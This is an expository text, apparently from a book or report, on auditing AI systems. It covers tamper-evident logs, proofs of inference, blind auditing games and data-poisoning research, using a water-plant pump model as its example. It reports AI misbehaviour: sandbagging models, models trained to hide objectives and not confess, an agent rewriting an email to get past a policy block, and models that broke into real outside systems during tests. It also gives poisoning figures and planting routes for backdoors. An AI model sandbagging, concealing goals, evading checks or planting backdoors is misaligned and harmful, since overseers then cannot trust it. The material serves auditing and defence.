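In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026) gives a typical design, in which the hash *h*_i of entry *i* with contents *r*_i is

*h*_i = SHA-256(*h*_(i−1), *i*, *r*_i),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes the record of the hot evening, its hash no longer matches, and repairing that hash breaks the link to the next entry. A checker recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch. *AuditWeave* (2026) tested such a log with 2,000 random changes, deletions, insertions and reorderings. The check found them all, and recording took only tens of microseconds per event.

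Someone with full control of the log can get round this by altering an entry and recalculating every later hash. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody else. If the plant sent both to the hospital every night, the hospital could prove it if anyone at the plant later rewrote an earlier day's entries.

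A signed attestation is a statement with a digital signature, such as "the model with hash A was trained on the data with hash B". The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who is responsible for the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. *AIBoMGen* (2026) addresses this by having a neutral platform run the training and record the data, settings and resulting model, instead of relying on the developer's account.

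### A second writer, and the problem of agents

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or missing when the log was first written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by calling other software. They modified the program that runs one agent so that it left a model reply out of its log in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

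Careful reading was not much better. When the team altered one item in a record, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. The team then kept a separate ledger of messages between the agent's program and the model, and checked the ledger and the log against each other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the team examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

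At the water plant, the pump's own controller may already log every speed command it receives. If so, an auditor can compare that log with the model's. A command with no matching recommendation could be a manual override or an entry missing from the model's log, and the operators' log should show which. The comparison is useful only if no one can edit both logs.

Agents also have more to record. Suppose the plant adds one that reads alarms, looks up the weather and sends maintenance orders. Its log must include the weather service's reply, because the same query will return something different tomorrow, and any failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, and then gets approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026)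 notes that an agent can reach the same decision through different lookups, so a replay test has to specify whether it compares decisions, steps or both.

Approval records are another weak point because the agent often writes them itself. Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate authorisation server that records which person approved which action, including details such as the recipient. The extra delay can be small. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that intercepts each action, checks it against policy and writes a signed log entry.

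### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private values in it. The supplier publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters. It then expresses the calculation as equations in whole-number arithmetic and proves that they all hold. Sumcheck, a common technique, checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds of random questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing every round.

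*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles current figures for the computing resources that proof systems need. One example is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Each system below ran on a single data-centre processor, but their settings differ too much for a strict ranking. A token is a word or part of one.

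| What the proof shows | System | Parameters | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committed model processed this input correctly | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| The committed model produced this output | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| A fine-tuning step used the committed data | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| The finished model reaches its claimed score | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

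Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. Generating one takes far longer because it has to account for every intermediate value, using much larger numbers than AI chips normally handle. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take 34 to 69 hours, roughly a thousand times as long as the training itself.

Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the supplier commits to all of a model's internal values but reveals only those along a path through the network. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. If a supplier altered only a small part of the calculation, a single check might miss it.

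A proof of inference would not have caught the pump model's fault, because the model calculated its bad advice correctly. A proof of training would not have caught it either, because the training used the committed records, including the wrong readings. These proofs are most useful when a supplier runs a secret model on its own servers and the plant wants to check that it is getting the model it approved. If a small model runs on the plant's own computer, an auditor can rerun it instead.

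### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed logs contain sensitive information. The plant's logs would show when each operator was slow to respond, and a hospital's might contain patients' records. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and calculates the chain from their hashes. The operator erases the encrypted contents after the retention period, and an auditor can still verify the chain. But nobody can replay a decision once its input is gone, so the retention period also limits how far back an auditor can investigate. Plain hashes can also reveal sensitive information, because anyone can find a four-digit staff number from its hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

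*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lets an operator disclose selected events and keep the rest encrypted. A supplier can similarly publish hashes of confidential training data and show the data only to an auditor, who can check it against the hashes. Verma and colleagues warn that companies sometimes invoke trade secrets to keep external auditors out. The plant can best prevent this before it buys the model, while it can still insist on a contract that requires a sealed copy of each version and gives an auditor the right to open it.

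## Testing whether an audit would find a hidden flaw

Good records and a right to inspect them give an auditor something to examine, but the auditor may still miss what is wrong. An audit is a detector, like a runtime monitor, so it has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*. If π is the probability that the system had a serious flaw before the audit, the probability that it has one despite a clean report is

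π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose one pump model in ten has a serious flaw and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 99% of flaws, a clean report lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 10% to about 0.1%. If it finds only a third, the probability is still about 7%. The two reports could be worded identically, so the hospital needs an estimate of *d*, the share of flaws the audit finds, before it relies on either.

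### What the auditor can see

Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters and the values it computes along the way, and are often allowed to retrain it. Auditors may also get the training data, internal documents and interviews with staff.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors with access to a system's internals can search for harmful inputs more effectively, and those who know how the developers built and tested the system can choose better tests of their own.

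The pump model has only four inputs, so auditors could query it on nearly every combination. They would see that it recommends "lower" on hot evenings, but they could not tell that this was wrong unless they knew how quickly the tank really empties. A maintenance log entry about the misreading level sensor might lead them to the fault in an afternoon. Querying is even less useful for finding a backdoor. If the trigger is six particular level readings in a row, and each reading can take 300 values, there are 729 trillion sequences to try.

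The usual objection to giving auditors deep access is that they could leak what they see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take this seriously in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their proposal covers the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose parameters are worth stealing. Privacy law and export controls also restrict who may see some of the material, and an auditor who works for several competitors could pass information between them.

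Most of their remedies come from other industries. Auditors can work on site or on monitored company computers, and a small separate team can handle the most sensitive material. Secure computing environments can also hide the auditors' tests from the company, so it can't train the model to pass them. One such system protects both sides' secrets, but its trials with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute covered only small systems outside production. At a water plant, the model's parameters are probably worth little to a thief, but documents about the control network would help an attacker.

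### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers of an audit report how much they can conclude from it.

| Level | Time and access | What a clean audit could support | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few internal documents | "We found no evidence of this dangerous ability in this system" | Abilities that only sophisticated tests reveal; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
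| 2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, sample logs, staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release rules this time | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all internals and training data, authority to examine anything | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
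| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. An audit of the pump model should cost far less, because the plant has only one small model and could give the auditor full access to it on the first day.

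The levels rank audits by access and effort, and the entries on what each level could miss are expert judgements. To measure a detection rate, testers have to give auditors systems whose flaws the testers already know.

### Auditors against planted flaws

In a blind auditing experiment, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective. The game shows that auditors can find such a flaw, but it gives little idea how often they would, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. It also included no models without a planted flaw, so it could not measure how often auditors report a flaw that isn't there.

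*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well as flawed ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five language models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to distinguish the sandbagging models from the sound ones using transcripts, prompts and the models' internals.

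The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three sound ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. This time they caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score a team would get by accusing every model.

Retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But similar training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate a detection rate.

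AuditBench gets a larger sample by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

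| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Control over how each reply begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Without the second AI model to write the prompts, this tool did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed the false leads.

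The best tools in this experiment needed no access to the model's internals, which seems to count against Casper's argument. But they needed more than a chat window, because the auditor had to control the format of the conversation. In the sandbagging game, the auditors caught the second model only after they were allowed to retrain it. Deep access seems worth having only if the auditors also have methods that can use it.

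Success rates also varied widely between models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confession. On those, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who quoted the 58% figure for a model of this second kind would be far too confident.

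Repeating an audit may not help, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but on one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Five more audits of the same kind would add almost nothing for the first behaviour and would probably still miss the second. Five audits would find 89% of the flaws (1 − 0.645⁵) only if each audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, whatever the flaw.

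AuditBench can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent had to make ten guesses every time. A plant operator who received ten guesses from every audit, most of them wrong, would need a way to check them.

### A blind test at the plant

The plant could run a similar experiment with little computing time if its pump model retrains in seconds. An outside engineer could train 60 versions, 30 sound and 30 with faults such as an offset sensor, a summer missing from the records or a backdoor. The auditors would examine them in random order, with the same access and time per model as in the real audit.

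If the auditors find all *n* planted faults, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is 0.05^(1/*n*), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The bound is 90% for 30 out of 30 and 74% for 10 out of 10. The 30 sound versions give the false-alarm rate. The weakest part of the experiment is the assumption, which the bound requires, that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that matter.

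### Planted and natural flaws

People can plant only the flaws they think of. If an engineer never considered that a level sensor might misread, the test would not include that flaw, and a perfect score would not show whether the auditors could find it.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs are easier, because brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw may be harder to find when a team has trained the model specifically to fool auditors than when the flaw arose by accident. Auditors in an auditing game also know there is probably a flaw to find. They may search less hard in a routine audit, where there usually isn't one.

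An audit can miss a real problem because it leaves out some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models broke into real outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, and the company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

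Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents is a small test of the search, because a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The company also already knew what the four looked like, so the test was not blind.

### Audits of whole systems

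An auditor could find every flaw in the pump model and still miss a fault in how the plant uses it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. For example, the auditor might test the model with a rule that sends any recommendation below 90% confidence to an operator, while the control room has since lowered the threshold to 60% to reduce interruptions.

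In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on AI audits that cover more than the model. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 69% assessed technical performance, but only seven (12.1%) assessed auditability, which included whether an audit was feasible and how much effort it would take. The other 51 may still describe systems that are easy to audit.

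Most of the 58 did not meet aviation's expectations for an audit. Nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Most had no external, independent auditor. Some drew conclusions about a whole system after measuring only its model, as in a study of software that classifies skin cancers. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so their review leaves out later work and probably many industry audits.

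Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer outsiders a more complete procedure. It has four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group, including users and affected communities
- a rubric that grades both the development process and its results
- a template for the final report

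Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, as the procedure worked in both organisations and brought up problems specific to each system. But the team was testing its own method, and neither system had a known list of flaws, so nobody can say what share the procedure found. They call for larger and longer studies. An obvious next step would be to plant a few flaws in the documents and settings as well as in the model, then see whether the interviews uncover them.

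### When private evidence changes the assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's reviewers read the unredacted internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or training.

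After seeing private examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict stayed the same, but it now depended more on the models' limited abilities, which are likely to grow. They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is a doubt about *d*.

This review was fairly light and based on one document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. For a review of an earlier report, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions together, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how much the assessment changed.

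METR later had much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the company that catastrophic risk had been low. But unlike the company, METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can do little to settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor with the same access might have reached a different view.

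### Independence and agreement between auditors

An auditor's independence affects the error rate as well as the appearance of fairness. Suppose an audit catches a certain flaw 80% of the time. If a supplier quietly commissions three independent audits and publishes only the most favourable, it will have a clean report despite the flaw 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If the contract requires the supplier to publish all three, the flaw will go unreported only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

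Brundage and colleagues would therefore standardise the terms of audits so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. From level 3 up, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. At the plant, the hospital could choose the auditor and receive the report at the same time as the supplier.

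When two auditors examine the same systems, the share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading. Two auditors who each pass 90% of systems at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two auditors agree on 91% of systems and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even a κ of 1 would not show that the auditors were right, because if both trust the same faulty sensor records, they will make the same mistake.

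Their separate lists of findings may be more useful. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if auditor A finds *n*_A flaws, auditor B finds *n*_B, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*_A × *n*_B / *m*.

If auditor A finds 12 flaws, auditor B finds 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This method needs no planted flaws, but it assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw if A has found it. The AuditBench results suggest otherwise, since some behaviours were easy to find and others were nearly impossible to find with the same methods. When both auditors find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. The plant would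 get a better estimate from two auditors who work differently, such as one who queries the model and one who starts with the maintenance log.

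## Measuring resilience to poisoning by attacking the system

To find out how easily somebody could plant a flaw in a model, testers have to carry out the attack themselves. They corrupt a copy of the training data, retrain the model on it and measure what changes. This differs from an audit, which looks for flaws the model already has.

### What an attacker can corrupt

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a vocabulary for such attacks. Its latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agents, and is taking comments on it until 18 December. The water plant has at least five targets:

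| What the attacker corrupts | Example at the plant | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Stored tank levels from past summers | When the plant first trains the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples a supplier uses to adapt a general model to this plant | At the next adaptation |
| Sensor feed used for retraining | Live readings that go into next month's records | At the next retraining |
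| Retrieved documents | A page of the online manual that an AI assistant consults | Whenever the assistant finds the page |
| An agent's memory | A saved note that a certain alarm is unreliable | In any later task that uses the note |

The attacks in the last two rows fall outside NIST's glossary definition of *data poisoning* because they leave the training data untouched. They still need testing, since one corrupted page can affect many later decisions. They are easier to repair than a poisoned model, which needs retraining or some other clean-up, because deleting the page removes it from future answers.

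INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, gives several examples of manipulated data. In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by interacting with it. The Russian-linked Pravda Network placed manipulated content in open sources such as Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training and retrieval systems may find it. In the example closest to the pump model, small changes to biomedical data could misdirect a clinical model for warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

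Attackers also have different aims. The previous edition of the taxonomy, NIST (2025), lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Availability poisoning damages the model's performance on all inputs (GovCIO Media, *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*), so ordinary tests have a good chance of revealing it. Targeted poisoning aims to cause one chosen error, such as "lower" on a particular evening. A backdoor produces the error on any input that contains the attacker's signal, called a trigger. A fourth type, model poisoning, alters the model itself.

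Manipulating an input at run time is called evasion, which is a different attack from poisoning. If someone sends the pump model a false tank level, its advice may be wrong, but the effect ends with the false reading. If the plant stores that reading and retrains on it, the tampering becomes poisoning and can affect the advice months later. A backdoor needs corrupt training data first, then a trigger at run time.

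### Two ways to count the poison

For a backdoor, testers usually report these measures:

Attack success rate = inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output / all inputs tested with the trigger

Clean accuracy = untampered inputs that the model gets right / all untampered inputs tested

Poisoning rate = *M* / *N*,

where *M* is the absolute number of corrupted examples and *N* is the size of the training set. A targeted attack concerns a single input, so testers retrain the model several times and count the share of runs in which it makes the chosen error.

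Evaluators need to compare the attack success rate with how often an unpoisoned model gives the output the attacker wants. If an unpoisoned pump model already recommends "lower" on 30% of the test evenings, a success rate of 35% after poisoning is mostly the model's ordinary behaviour.

The poisoning rate and the absolute number of poisoned records can give opposite impressions of risk. A thousand corrupted records are 0.95% of one year's data at the plant but 0.095% of ten years' data. If an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed share of the records, training on ten years of data instead of one means the attacker must corrupt ten times as many. If the attacker needs a fixed number, the extra data gives no protection and adds nine years in which somebody could have tampered with the records.

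Which view is right depends partly on the attacker's aim. In the earlier example of a model that averages 20 past readings, ten bad ones raised the prediction by 10 centimetres. If the model averaged 200 readings, the same ten would raise it by only 1 centimetre, because the clean readings would dilute them. Clean training data dilutes a backdoor less. The backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in that data, so the model learns little from it about how to respond to the trigger.

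General damage does seem to follow the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same design. They measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a model finds ordinary text. It was roughly

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. Doubling the clean data halves ε and divides the damage by 2^*a*. The two constants changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a value measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

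### When 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two views for backdoors. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of training text with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, but gave some of the smaller models half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

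The team measured how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts. A rise above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, over 600 times as many as the attack needed.

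Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, trying to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded at similar rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, they taught a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

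Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high in the fine-tuning tests. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally. An auditor who guessed almost the right trigger would therefore probably see nothing unusual.

The study has important limits. Its backdoors were simple, and the team did not give the models the realistic later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

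### Later experiments

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, partly replicated the result with a different behaviour. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to carry out a hidden action, repeating this 161 times and varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples were almost half the data. Chance mattered a great deal near the threshold, where four runs with the same amounts of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

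The most demanding test so far is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Success meant running a command the attacker had chosen. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training:

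| Model size | Success with an ordinary-looking trigger | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are not directly comparable with the others, because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 28% on this measure if attempts were independent. The measure is reasonable for an agent that is exposed to the trigger many times, but it would overstate the risk to a system exposed to it once.

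Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model with the rare trigger. In single training runs, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% at the 0.1% poisoning rate to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. In the earlier study, 250 documents were enough to reliably produce gibberish, so that number isn't a universal threshold. The poisoning didn't show up in clean tests, where the poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

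The difficulty of planting a given number of documents is a separate question. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public web comments would reach a training set, by simulating the planting instead of doing it on live sites. About 3.4% of sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the developers' filters. Multiplying the three gives an inclusion probability *p* of about 0.13%. To plant *n* documents, an attacker has to attempt *n*/*p* pages, or about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. Advertisements, another possible route, practically never reached the extracted text.

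An operator can use the same calculation to compare how long an attack would take with how long the plant would take to notice an intruder. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 corrupted records and screening lets through one tampered record in 20. The attacker must then tamper with 20,000 records, which takes 69 days at 288 a day. Without screening, it takes three and a half days.

The effect of model size on vulnerability to poisoning is still unsettled. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, and found the opposite after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The disagreement between these results could come from differences in the targeted behaviour, the training or how each team measured success.

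### Misinformation in medical models

In 2025 Alber and colleagues reported a similar experiment on medical language models. They planted false medical information in a popular training data set and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that with 0.001% misinformation in the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

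The 0.001% figure is a poor measure of the attacker's effort without the size of the data set. It would be ten documents out of a million, or 10,000 out of a billion.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that screens the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, the defence caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Screening answers can work even if nobody knows which training documents were false.

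The screen's precision would probably be lower in a hospital, for the same reason that most of the pump monitor's alarms were false. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the two figures imply that the screen also flagged about 21% of the sound answers. If only one answer in 100 were harmful in everyday use, about 4% of the flagged answers would be harmful. The screen also depends on the knowledge graph being correct and current, so the graph needs protection from tampering too.

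### Averages hide the easiest and hardest targets

Many researchers test targeted attacks on randomly chosen inputs and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, showed that this average can be misleading. They tried to make an image classifier give each of 100 pictures of planes each of the nine possible wrong labels. For each of the 900 combinations of picture and label, they corrupted 1% of the training images and retrained the model eight times.

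The average success rate was 78.94%, but it poorly describes both the 58.67% of combinations that worked every time and the 17.44% that worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of attacks report results on the hardest targets, since success on easy ones is weak evidence that an attack is powerful. Defenders should instead examine the easiest targets and protect them first. An attacker who wants any serious error at the plant will choose the evening that is easiest to corrupt, so the average over all evenings would understate the danger.

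The team also proposed a way to find easy targets without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and checked, after each of 40 passes through the data, whether each model classified a given picture correctly. The share of correct answers is the picture's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. Among pictures of planes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on those with the lowest EPA and 47.28% on those with the highest. The finished model's confidence was not a substitute for EPA. In one comparison, confidence was above 99% for both hard and easy targets, although attacks on them succeeded an average of 47% and 91% of the time, respectively.

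EPA is a rough guide, however. In a random sample of 200 pictures, its correlation with success under the same attack was only −0.14, so it seems better at separating the extremes than at ranking the pictures between them. EPA also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories and only 500 training pictures in each. In one test, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials with the lowest-scoring pictures and 66% with the highest-scoring, the reverse of what the method predicts. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to models that had not learned the task well enough.

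The consequences of poisoning the pump model matter as much as how easy it is to poison. The model has few sound records of a burst main on a hot evening, so it may be easy to mislead about the case that matters most to the hospital. The plant should test such cases individually.

### Inconsistent tests of defences

Evaluations of defences have similar problems. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. About 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small, simple images, and only about 20% used the much harder ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and roughly 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs.

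The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on about 15 defences, using five attacks, four model designs and three sets of images. These are some of their averages for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
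| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 98.7% | 81.0% |

At the 0.5% rate, AIBD left a model that was wrong on more than 96% of ordinary images, and it did almost the same damage when there was no attack. A paper that reported only attack success at that rate could still present AIBD as perfect. BadExpert preserved the model's accuracy but left most of the backdoor working.

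The ranking of defenses also depends on the poisoning rate. NAD and PDB were more effective with 20% of the data poisoned than with 0.5%, perhaps because heavy poisoning is easier to detect. A test that used only heavy poisoning would overstate their protection against an attacker who poisons very little of the data.

Results on one set of images also did not carry over to another. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked well, cutting attack success to below 1% and keeping clean accuracy at about 71%. NAD, one of the best defences on CIFAR-100, severely reduced the model's accuracy, and several others did not finish within ten hours. Across ten runs of one CIFAR-100 experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half the defences.

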